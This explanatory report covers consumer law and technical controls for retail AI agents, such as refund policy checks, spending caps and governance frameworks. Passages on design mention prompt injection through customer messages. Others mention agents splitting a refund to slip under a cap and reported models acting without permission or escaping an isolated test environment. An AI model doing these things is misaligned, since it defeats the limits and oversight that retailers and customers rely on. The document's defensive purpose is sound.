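The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. This guidance appears in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March. It is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but a business that breaks the underlying law risks a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

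In one of its examples, a refund agent, the CMA asks businesses to build in customers' rights over faulty goods, their right to cancel many online purchases, and any extra promises the retailer has made, such as a longer returns period. Someone with suitable experience should then regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers to check that it applied the right time limits and amounts. If the agent repeatedly fails to apply the longer returns period, the retailer should quickly correct the agent's instructions.

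These duties make wrongful refusals a greater legal risk than generous refunds. If the agent overpays, the retailer loses money, but the customer is unlikely to complain. If it tells buyers of faulty goods that they have no right to a refund, the retailer may be breaking the law in thousands of conversations before anyone notices, and a limit on payments won't prevent that.

The CMA also asks for "a human in the loop" who actively checks that decisions are correct, but in its refund example it asks only for regular review. A retailer can therefore probably let its agent settle small claims alone if someone competent reads enough of them afterwards. The CMA also says a business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions.

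The CMA also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications. The DRCF published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026 to encourage debate and said it should not be taken as an indication of policy. By late 2026 the regulators had taken a firmer position. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), quotes them as saying that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

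In the joint statement summarised by Lewis Silkin, the regulators ask businesses to work out how a customer will know an agent is acting for her, how she gives it permission, what commercial interests influence its recommendations, who is responsible for errors and how she can get them corrected. The regulators leave much of this to businesses.

The forum's *Consumer Interest and AI* report followed, drawing partly on responses to DRCF's *Call for Input*, which closed in July 2026. Respondents generally wanted the companies involved in an AI product to share responsibility, with a simple way for customers to complain. They considered approval before purchase, spending limits and a clear off switch essential, and some asked for traceable logs, which would also serve as evidence in a dispute. These views create no new duties, but they are consistent with one survey in the report, in which 66%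 of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and only 11% trusted it to place an order.

### Who pays when a shopping agent buys the wrong thing

With a shopping agent, the customer gives the authority. Suppose she asks her agent for one box of twelve candles and it orders twelve boxes. She never agreed to that, but she gave the agent her login and card, and the retailer received an order that looked valid. Retailers usually settle the matter in their terms and conditions.

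Under Target's terms, updated on 22 March 2026 and quoted by Thubron, the twelve boxes would be "considered transactions authorized by you", and the customer would be responsible for reviewing what the agent did. Target does not guarantee that an agent will act as the customer intends. A spokesperson said shoppers could still return or exchange the products under the normal policy.

Walmart puts more emphasis on the remedy, saying that its returns policy covers agents' mistakes. Its Agent Profiles also let customers set spending limits. Thubron reports that Walmart warns shoppers that its AI can misunderstand them and tells them to check their purchases.

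The two policies may not differ much in practice for the candles, since either way the customer pays first and then sends eleven boxes back. The difference is likely to matter more for goods that a retailer does not normally take back, such as fresh food or personalised gifts. Under an ordinary returns policy, for example, she would have to keep twelve birthday cakes. If Walmart's promise covers such cases, it is worth considerably more than Target's, but a shopper would need to confirm that in the policy itself. A retailer can also change a voluntary returns policy, within the limits of consumer law.

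UK law narrows the gap by giving most online shoppers 14 days after delivery to cancel without giving a reason. They can cancel whether they or their agent made the mistake, although they may have to pay the return postage. Exceptions include food that spoils quickly and personalised goods.

The word "authorized" in Target's terms may also affect a customer's claim against the bank. Card issuers normally protect customers against unauthorised payments, but a payment by an agent the customer appointed may not count as unauthorised. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes the head of a security company, who says banks treat such purchases as the customer's responsibility, but one vendor's opinion is weak evidence of how banks in general would respond. The article describes American Express as the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

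It is also not yet clear in the UK whether two forms of card protection apply to purchases through an AI platform, according to a warning from the consumer group Which? reported in Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). One, Section 75, makes a credit card company jointly liable for many purchases costing between £100 and £30,000. The other, chargeback, lets a bank reclaim a payment from the seller.

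The agent's supplier is another possible source of compensation. Meta launched Muse, an agent that shops for its users, in the UK on 24 November 2026, with Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Asos among the brands taking part. According to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*, the CMA's chief executive said Meta had made its terms fairer after talks with the regulator. Media Drum World reports that those terms now commit Meta to "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse.

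According to *بوليتيكو*, Elbalad's Arabic summary of a Politico comparison, Meta's US terms cap its liability at $250 unless it has been grossly negligent, fraudulent or guilty of deliberate misconduct. The UK terms have no cap. But no court has yet ruled on what reasonable skill and care means for an AI agent, and a customer may find it hard to prove that a wrong order resulted from Meta's lack of care rather than her own vague request.

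These terms help little if nobody can establish who gave the order. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical traveller whose household assistant spends 120,000 of her air miles overnight. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or an intruder may have taken over the account, but the airline can see only that someone redeemed the miles. Delta allows agents that use a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible for overseeing them. After finding unintended purchases and account changes, United said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised agents.

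According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) advises the UK financial firms it regulates to establish whether they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also advises them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, given the potential liability. Retailers outside financial services could sensibly ask the same questions before opening their checkout to agents.

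A retailer that connects its systems to another company's agent can settle some of this by contract. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) recommends that the parties specify what the agent may do, what records each side can see, who can suspend a feature and who pays for errors. It gives particular attention to updates. A retailer might be happy for an agent to check an order's status but want to assess separately a feature that lets it request refunds. A supplier with a general right to update its product could add that feature without asking.

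### Which retail agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it gives a disappointed customer no general right to compensation. Its requirements depend on what a system is for, so they can be very different for two agents that run on the same model.

| Use in retail | Position under the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers or deciding refund requests | Transparency duty only | 2 August 2026 |
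| Matching invoices or ordering stock | Usually neither transparency nor high-risk duties | None |
| Screening job applicants, or allocating work by employees' behaviour or personal traits | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing an individual shopper's creditworthiness | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Acting as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as some toys | High-risk if product law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

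Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. Papers that still give the original start date are outdated.

The transparency duty is fairly light. The provider of a system that deals directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A retailer that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name may count as the provider.

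A retailer has much heavier duties when it uses a high-risk AI system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them, and tell employees and their representatives before using the system in the workplace. A person whom the retailer's decision significantly affects can often demand an explanation of the system's role in that decision.

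An agent can move into the high-risk group when its tasks change, even if its model and name stay the same. If a retailer lets its customer service agent offer payment by instalments and decide which shoppers can afford them, the agent becomes high-risk because it now assesses creditworthiness, even if most of its work is still answering questions about parcels. Adding a check only for financial fraud would not make the agent high-risk, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its credit category.

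### When a customer can insist on a person

Data protection law gives a customer a more direct right. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that are made by automated means alone and have a legal or similarly significant effect on her. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, she can give her side, contest the outcome and ask for a person to intervene.

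Standard examples are an automatic refusal of credit and the rejection of a job application that no person has read. Refused refunds are less certain. Losing £40 would not seriously affect most people's lives, but European regulators count an effect on someone's contractual rights as a legal effect, so refusing money the customer is owed may qualify. Closing a customer's account on suspicion of returns fraud is a stronger case. A retailer unsure which decisions qualify could offer every refused customer a review.

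A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee press a button at the end of the process. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision where a lender relied heavily on it. *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, draws a similar lesson from the UK regulators' March paper, that human involvement in decisions with significant consequences has to be real.

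The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's own rules on automated decisions. Companies can now make significant automated decisions more freely, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health information. They must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Under the Act, a decision is automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, plans guidance on agentic AI for spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data* (Malcolm, 2026).

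This right takes much less staff time than sign-off because the agent generally decides first and a person steps in only if the customer objects. If the hypothetical refund agent refused 5% of its 10,000 daily requests and one in ten of those customers asked for a person, staff would have 50 cases a day to reconsider. At ten minutes each, that is a little over eight hours of work, or roughly one employee, while checking every request in advance would take 42.

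## Limiting what a retailer's agent may do

A retailer often has to honour what its agent did even when the agent broke its mandate, so a mandate is most useful if it prevents the wrong action. A written mandate can't do this until someone turns each line into a software setting or test, which is much easier for some lines than others.

### From a written mandate to software

A usable mandate covers the agent's purpose, its tools, the data it may see, caps on value and rate, actions it may never take, and an expiry date. For the invented refund agent, these might look as follows:

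| Part | What the owner writes | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide refund requests from online customers | Policy check refuses a refund with no open request behind it |
| Tools | "Look up order", "issue refund" | The platform connects no other tools |
| Data | Only the orders of the customer in the conversation | "Look up order" takes the customer's identity from the website login |
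| Caps | £100 per refund without sign-off, with further caps per order, customer, hour and day | Policy check keeps running totals |
| Never | Refund more than the customer paid, or pay a different card | Policy check refuses, whoever asks |
| Expiry | 1 December 2026 | Policy check refers every refund after that date |

Small design choices can greatly affect whose data an agent can reach. If the model supplies the customer's name to the "look up order" tool, a shopper who types a neighbour's name may see the neighbour's orders. Taking the identity from the login prevents this, because the model can then look up only the logged-in customer's orders.

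Purpose is the hardest of the six to enforce. Software can confirm that a refund request exists, but it can't easily tell whether the agent is handling it sensibly. The expiry date partly makes up for this, because the owner must then reread the mandate and decide whether it still fits.

Some checks can run before the agent starts work. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose confirming that the company has recorded the agent's purpose, risk class and owner, that the time is within permitted hours, and that the agent's definition still matches the registered version. These checks depend only on the agent, so they take little computation and the software needn't repeat them at every step.

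### One refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose a customer reports that her £60 headphones arrived dead. The model outputs a call to "issue refund" with the order number, the item and the amount. Before any money moves, the policy check asks:

1. Is the mandate in force, and does it include this tool?
2. Does the order belong to the logged-in customer, and does it contain the headphones?
3. Is £60 no more than she paid for them, less anything already refunded?
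4. Will the money go back to the original card?
5. Do the totals for the order, the customer, the hour and the day stay within their caps?

If every answer is yes, the check allows the refund and the payment system pays it. If the model had written £600 by mistake, the check would block the refund, since no reviewer should approve ten times the price. If the refund would take the customer past her monthly cap, the check would refer it to a reviewer, because a run of claims is unusual but may be honest. Refunds over a cap should generally go to a reviewer, since a customer with faulty goods is still entitled to her money even when the agent can't approve the refund.

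The framework by Kaptein and colleagues has similar outcomes, which they call pass, steer and block. Steering can mean asking a person or sending the agent a hint. For example, after a message from the software that a refund exceeds the price paid, the agent can correct £600 to £60 and carry on.

A hint can also help the model get around the limit. If the hint includes the fact that £140 is too much for one refund, the model may propose two refunds of £70. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a constraint can lead an agent to act in a way nobody anticipated. A retailer should therefore test what its agent does after a refusal, and could end the agent's part in a conversation after two or three refusals.

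If the policy check fails, the retailer must either hold all refunds or let them through unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider holding the only acceptable default where a regulator requires the check. It is probably right for refunds too, because most customers can wait an hour for £60, and an hour of unchecked refunds could be expensive.

They also recommend running a new rule in a mode that only flags actions, then comparing the flags with a sample of real cases before enforcing the rule. A returns manager could apply a proposed cap to last month's refunds and see which honest claims it would have delayed.

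### Rights to read, propose and execute

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task needs. For an agent, it helps to separate the rights to read information, propose an action and execute it. The refund agent needs to read orders and propose refunds, but it doesn't need the login to the payment system, which can accept refund instructions only from the policy check.

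This separation determines whether the check can actually block a payment. If the agent holds the payment login and its code is only supposed to call the policy check first, a bug or a bad edit could skip that step. Kaptein and colleagues call this voluntary compliance, as opposed to enforced compliance, where no action can take effect without passing through the check. They add that an agent able to write and run its own code may find a way around the check. A refund agent doesn't need that ability, so the simplest precaution is to withhold it.

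Ordinary access control allows or blocks whole kinds of action. It can stop an agent from issuing refunds at all, but in its basic form it treats a £14 refund and a £14,000 refund alike. Some systems can attach an amount to a permission, but they usually can't consider what the agent did earlier in the day, which matters for several of the caps below.

Permission to read data deserves the same care, even though reading moves no money. An agent that can see every customer's address can reveal one in a reply, and a policy check that examines only tool calls won't catch this. The surest protection is not to give the agent access to the addresses.

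### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

The quickest way to limit an agent is to write "never refund more than £100" in its prompt, the instructions the model receives with each task. This is worth doing because the model usually follows the instruction and so proposes fewer refunds over the limit. But the prompt can't stop the payment if the model proposes a £140 refund anyway.

The model also reads text from outside the company, such as customers' messages and suppliers' invoices. In a prompt injection, someone puts text in this material that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The model receives the retailer's rules and the outsider's text through the same channel, and can't always distinguish which to follow. A policy check is harder to mislead because it uses the amount, the order and the card, and ignores the text.

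Even with that protection, an injected instruction could lead the agent to pay £90 for an undamaged lamp, and the payment would pass every test in the list above. The caps would then limit how much the retailer loses.

Better models don't necessarily stay within their instructions more reliably. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it would go ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

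Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A retailer faces the same trade-off because it wants an agent to keep trying when a customer can't find her order number, but not to look for ways around a refund limit.

### How reliably models follow a shop's rules

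The best-known test of such limits is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a customer-service software company. Its retail part has 115 tasks set in an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent receives a written policy, seven tools that change records and eight that don't. A second language model plays the customer.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it returns only the bottle and its replies include both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

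Software marks the agent by comparing the shop's final records with the one correct result and checking the replies for the required facts. This is quick and objective, but it misses some policy breaches. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it issued a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires.

The shop also shows the difference between a prompt and a limit. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the rule on confirmation exists only in the written policy, so the agent can break it.

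A retailer needs the agent to succeed repeatedly. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*.

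If an agent has a 95% chance of success on every attempt, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.95^8, or about 66%. This assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the agent always succeeded at 95% of tasks and always failed at the rest, its average success rate and its pass^8 (the chance of completing the same task eight times in a row) would both be 95%. About 66% is the lowest possible pass^8 for an agent that averages 95%.

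In the 2024 results, OpenAI's GPT-4o, among the best models then available, succeeded at about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but at about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been only 2%, so the failures must have clustered in certain tasks. Clustered failures are easier to plan for than scattered ones, because the agent's owner can find the kinds of request that regularly go wrong and send them to staff.

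Scores have since risen a lot. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that kept the retail tasks and added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also operate tools. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the *Tau2 Retail* table on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, with 91.9%. The 23 models listed averaged 75.2%, and nobody had independently verified any of the results.

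LLM Stats' *tau3 bench*, which covers a later version of the benchmark called τ³-bench, listed only four models in June 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro led with 72.9%, and all four scores came from the models' own developers. Both tables predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may well score higher.

Agents did much worse on τ-Knowledge, a test Sierra released in March 2026, in which they had to find the relevant policies in a large collection of documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. Even when the testers gave models the right documents, the best result was about 40%. Many retailers keep their returns rules in a similar collection, so the retail scores above may overstate how well an agent would do if it had to search for those rules.

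*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for studying reliability because errors can build up over a long conversation and the agent must follow explicit rules, such as refund policies. The scores support the conclusion that a retailer shouldn't rely on the model alone to keep to a refund limit. A retailer can't use them to estimate its own error rate, though, because the testers designed the tasks to be difficult and a failed task might be either a wrongful refund or a missing fact in a reply.

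### Caps on the refund agent

At 10,000 requests a day, the £100 cap on each refund would still allow £1 million of refunds a day, compared with an expected £400,000. The owner can narrow this gap by also capping running totals, but each added cap delays refunds for some honest customers.

| Cap without sign-off | What it prevents | Honest customers it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| £100 per refund | One very large mistaken payment | Anyone returning an expensive item |
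| £100 per order | A £140 claim paid as two refunds of £70 | Someone whose order contained two broken £70 lamps |
| £200 per customer in 30 days | Repeated claims from one account | Someone who orders several coats to try on and sends most back |
| £50,000 per hour | A sudden fault or an overnight attack | Everyone who writes in after a lorry-load of parcels gets wet |
| £500,000 per day | A fault that lasts all day | Shoppers returning presents after Christmas |

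The per-customer cap greatly reduces how much a lone fraudster can take. Someone who claims £100 a day could take £3,000 in a month under the per-refund cap alone, but only £200 with both caps. But a group with 500 accounts could still take £100,000. The retailer can make this harder by also totalling refunds for each payment card and delivery address, though people who share a house may then use up one another's allowance.

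Suppose a bad update makes the agent pay £100 on every request. The daily cap would stop it after 5,000 refunds. If the busiest hour normally brings 1,000 requests and £40,000 of refunds, the retailer could set an hourly cap of £50,000, which would stop the agent after 500 refunds. Reaching that cap should pause the agent until the owner has checked it. If the agent restarted automatically the next hour, it could pay out another £50,000 each hour until it reached the daily cap.

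A small error can stay within all of these limits. If the agent paid £9 too much on every refund, the retailer would lose £90,000 a day while the total stayed at £490,000, just inside the daily cap. Checking each refund against the price paid would catch the error when the customer is due a full refund. But no record contains the right amount for a partial refund, such as one for a scratched table, so someone has to read a sample of those cases.

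A customer can also open two chats about one order at the same time. The policy check might then find no earlier refund in either case and allow £70 twice. Kaptein and colleagues identify this as a weakness of systems that update shared records with a slight delay. To prevent it, the policy check has to reserve the first £70 before allowing the payment, so that the second request is checked against the new total.

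A retailer can estimate the burden on honest customers from its own history. If 2% of requests exceeded the per-customer cap, reviewers would have 200 more cases a day, or nearly seven hours of work at two minutes each. That may be acceptable, but if 20% exceeded the cap, the retailer would need about eight more reviewers.

Kaptein and colleagues formalise the same choice as maximising the value of completed tasks while keeping expected breaches below a set "risk budget". A policy check that refused everything would prevent breaches, but it would also block every refund.

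### Breaches made of permitted actions

Some breaches appear only when someone looks at several actions together. Suppose a thief has a customer's password and asks the customer service agent to change the delivery address, which its mandate allows. The thief then reports a £60 lamp missing, and the delivery agent sends another one to the new address, which its mandate also allows.

The framework in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, which its subtitle calls "Policies on Paths", covers this kind of case. A path is the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far. Kaptein and colleagues define each policy as a function, π(A, P, s\*, Σ), with four inputs:

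- A is the agent's identity, together with its registered details.
- P is the path so far.
- s\* is the action the agent now proposes.
- Σ is a record the company shares across all its agents.

The policy function outputs the probability, from 0 to 1, that a proposed action breaks the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same output and an auditor can reproduce the decision. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it changes what the agent is likely to propose but does not evaluate the proposal.

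In the missing-lamp case, the customer service agent changes the address, and the change goes into the shared record. When the delivery agent proposes the replacement, a policy requires a person to review the case because the address changed within the past seven days. This will annoy an honest customer who has just moved, but she can probably answer a question or two that the thief can't. The same record could stop the customer in the earlier example from receiving both a refund and a replacement.

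The software can keep a short summary of facts such as whether an address has changed, how much the customer has received and whether a person has approved the case. It can update this summary after every step, so it needn't reread the whole history each time. Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful policies to be simple tests of such a summary.

A few policies produce a graduated score. In one example, the company labels its data by sensitivity, and the score for sending anything outside the company depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read. If the highest sensitivity level is four, an agent that had read level-three customer records would score 0.75 for emailing a supplier. An agent that had read only public product descriptions would get a low score for the same email.

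The framework combines the scores by multiplying the chances that each policy is not broken and subtracting the result from one. With many policies, this can block harmless actions. Twenty policies, each with a 5% risk of being broken, give a combined score of 64%, although none would cause concern alone. The result also means little unless the scores are real probabilities, and in the existing software they are only severity ratings. For now, a retailer would do better with plain yes-or-no rules where it can write them.

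The paper contains no experiments. Its working example is a product from Kyvvu, a company two of the three researchers are affiliated with, and they leave measuring its delays and calibrating its scores to future work. They also assume that agents don't plan ways around the checks. They considered this assumption reasonable for agents in March 2026, but fragile. That summer, CBS News reports, models in an OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. An ordinary refund agent has far fewer tools than those models had, but the assumption now looks weaker.

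### AgentBound

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026), by two eBay researchers and an independent colleague, proposes a system that fits the refund problem more closely. It starts with an agent that has valid permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount. That permission can't settle whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval, requires the customer's consent or falls in a period when the company has suspended refunds.

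The AgentBound framework checks each action against three separate authorities. Delegated authorisation covers what the agent may access and spend. A "behavioral constitution", signed by the owner, contains the owner's rules on when the agent should act and when it should ask. A site action contract describes the action's effect on the system, including whether it can be reversed.

Each authority can permit the action, require a review or deny it, and the strictest decision applies. Suppose the refund agent proposes £80 for a customer who changed her address yesterday. The authorisation and the site contract both permit the refund, but the owner's rules require a review of recent changes, so it goes to a person. That person's approval satisfies only the review requirement. If the authorisation had a £50 limit, the refund would remain blocked even if the reviewer approved it.

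Kaul and colleagues suggest including thresholds in the constitution based on the model's confidence, so that the agent asks for help when confidence is low. These thresholds are useful for catching genuine uncertainty, but a retailer should be careful with them because they make the limit depend partly on the model again. Kaul and colleagues recognise that an attacker might manipulate the confidence figure.

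AgentBound also covers agents that run unattended. The owner grants a standing delegation, which sets the widest permitted scope, the schedule and an end date, but can't itself authorise any action. For each run, the system uses it to create a short-lived task delegation under the latest version of the owner's rules. A stock agent that places orders every night could have a standing delegation until the end of December and a new one-hour task delegation each evening. If the owner lowered the spending limit on Tuesday afternoon, the new limit would apply that night without anyone reauthorising the agent.

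Kaul and colleagues specified the architecture and the signed receipts that record each decision, and they say they will release a reference implementation. They also designed a benchmark, AgentBound-Bench, which would measure how often the system reaches the right verdict and what share of forbidden actions gets through. They have not yet reported results from it, and the paper describes no use of the system on eBay's marketplace.

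Prompt injection is out of scope, though the system would still check whatever a misled agent proposed. The system will enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one, so the main practical question for a shop is whether its returns managers can write good enough constitutions.

### Evidence before action

The policy check relies on facts that an agent may get wrong. For example, it might propose a refund for a coat because the customer wrote that she had posted it back. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring the agent to obtain signed evidence from independent systems before it takes a high-risk action. The idea comes from institutions such as medicine, where a doctor may reason freely but needs a valid licence and a patient record to prescribe a controlled drug.

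For a £300 coat, the process might work like this:

1. The agent tells a central hub that it wants to refund the coat. The hub issues a random reference number for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The warehouse system signs a statement that it has received the coat. The payment system signs another that the customer paid £300 and has had no refund.
3. The agent delivers both statements to the hub, which checks the signatures, the reference number and the expiry times.
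4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the facts. If they satisfy it, the hub issues the refund or gives the agent a permission that covers only this refund. Otherwise it refuses.

The agent only passes on the warehouse's signed statement. It can't forge the signature, and the reference number stops it from reusing evidence from another return. A prompt injection might persuade the model that the coat has arrived, but it wouldn't produce the signed statement.

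This works well for returned goods and badly for many complaints. If a customer says that her lamp arrived broken and she has thrown it away, no independent system can verify her claim. The delivery company can confirm only that it delivered a box, and the photograph came from her. The retailer must either trust her, which may be sensible for £30, or ask a person to decide.

Salfeld-Nebgen describes other limits of the method. A signature shows where a statement came from, but the statement may still be false, for example if a warehouse worker scanned the wrong parcel. Facts can change between the check and the payment. An agent could also pursue a harmful aim through a series of actions that each have proper evidence. Collecting the statements takes time and engineering work, so Salfeld-Nebgen thinks the method may be disproportionate for routine operations. A retailer might reserve it for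 expensive returns and changes to suppliers' bank details.

A proof of concept has been public since May 2026. The paper's worked examples are software deployment and medical prescribing, and it gives no measurements of speed or error. Nobody has yet shown what the method would cost a shop with thousands of returns a day.

### Passing authority between agents

When one agent gives work to another, the second should have no more authority than the first. Suppose the refund agent starts a helper to examine a photo. The helper needs to see the photo and return a description. It doesn't need the "issue refund" tool or the customer's order history, and its access can end after a minute.

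Any money a helper agent spends must also come out of the remaining allowance of the agent that started it. Otherwise, the refund agent, limited to £100 per order, could start five helpers with the same limit, and together they could pay £500 on one order.

The customer service agent has no power to issue refunds, but it may forward a customer's complaint to the refund agent, which then decides under its own mandate. If the refund agent treated the message as a trusted instruction and skipped its checks, the customer service agent would gain refund powers that nobody gave it. The policy check should therefore apply the same tests to a refund request whether it comes from a customer or another agent.

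A helper can also pass information back to the agent that started it. It might read sensitive customer records and return a harmless-looking summary, after which the first agent emails a supplier. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the first agent should at least inherit the highest sensitivity level of anything its helper read, so that the rule on outside emails still works. They consider the rest of the problem unsolved, including whether a helper's breach should count against the agent that started it.

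### Rules that need judgement

Limits such as "treat the customer fairly" are the hardest to put into software. Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, and on day 32 a man asks to return a coat he bought for his mother, who has since died. The policy check would flag the return as late, but a good shop assistant would probably take the coat back.

One approach is to give the agent a small, defined area of discretion. For example, it could choose whether to accept returns up to seven days late for goods under £50, and refer anything beyond that to a person. These limits are easy to enforce, but the agent's judgement within them is harder to control, and customers who are good at pleading may get more than others.

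Another approach, described in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), combines fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions with a second language model that assesses ambiguous ones. In the conversation about the coat, the second model could flag that the agent had dismissed a bereaved customer too briskly.

Kaptein and colleagues are warier, because a model may give different answers to the same question, which makes decisions difficult to audit. They would treat the judge's opinion as one more step in the path, which a fixed policy then takes into account. A retailer could let the second model send a case to a person but not raise a cap or approve a payment that the fixed rules forbid. A wrong opinion would then take up some staff time. The two models may also miss the same problems, particularly if they come from the same supplier.

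Developers can easily use a language model where a simple test would do. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their framework with a customer-service email agent that must ask for approval once it has written an email. In the activity log they print, a language model reads the progress records to decide whether the email exists. Ordinary software could have looked for the entry and been right every time. The example is an illustration rather than a trial, so it can't show how well the model handles ambiguous cases.

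The retailer can check some parts of fairness with ordinary tests. It could send the agent the same complaint in fluent and in broken English and compare the refunds, or require that the agent always offer to connect the customer to a person before closing a claim about faulty goods. These tests would catch some unfair treatment, but they would miss the case of the man with the coat unless someone had thought of a similar one beforehand.

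## Limits that customers set on shopping agents

The customer, rather than the retailer, sets the limits on a shopping agent, and another company usually runs the software. Before accepting an order, the retailer needs to know which agent sent it, which customer the agent is acting for and what that customer allowed.

### Which agent, for whom, and with what permission

The simplest way for an agent to shop is to use the customer's login. The retailer then knows whose account placed the order, but not whether the customer or her software placed it, or what she had told the software to buy. Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* quotes Walmart as saying that it built an alternative because purchases by the customer and by her agent all appeared together.

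The password manager 1Password has a product that asks the customer to approve a login and then fills in the sign-in form itself, so the agent never receives the password. The shop may still see an ordinary login, however.

A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth lets a shop check which company runs an agent. The company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's requests are signed with the secret key, and the shop checks the signature with the public key. Search Engine Journal reports that Meta's shopping agent, Muse, has signed some of its requests this way since about 12 October 2026, according to the bot-protection company DataDome. The signature identifies Meta, but it can't show that a particular customer asked for a particular lamp.

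Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are also drafting a Personal Agent Protocol, a common way for agents to introduce themselves to businesses. More than 40 companies are helping to shape it, but on 1 November its website listed no business using it with customers.

Retailers probably have some time to work this out. The chief executive of DoorDash, a delivery company, said it had received "maybe several hundred orders in total" from outside agents. The company handled 993 million orders in a single quarter, more than a million for every order from an agent.

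### Walmart's Agent Profiles and Agent Gateway

Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (21 October 2026) introduced Agent Profiles, the Agent Gateway and new terms for AI agents. A profile is a separate entry for one agent inside the customer's Walmart account. The Gateway connects the agent directly to Walmart's shopping systems, so the agent doesn't have to click through web pages designed for people.

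Suppose a customer wants Muse to buy a television. Put together from etailment's *Walmart* (2026), a German trade report, and PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026), the process runs roughly like this:

1. She tells Muse what she wants. Muse sends her to Walmart to sign in, and she then returns to the conversation.
2. Muse passes her request through the Gateway, and Walmart's systems return products that match.
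3. When the first product goes into the basket, she sets up a profile for Muse and chooses its spending limit and approval rules.
4. She pays within the conversation, using a card already saved in her Walmart account. Muse can't add or change a card, and doesn't receive the unencrypted card details.
5. The order appears in her purchase history, marked as Muse's.

Walmart asks customers to approve purchases by default, according to Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*. Customers can instead let the agent buy without approval up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. They can also delete the profile at any time, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

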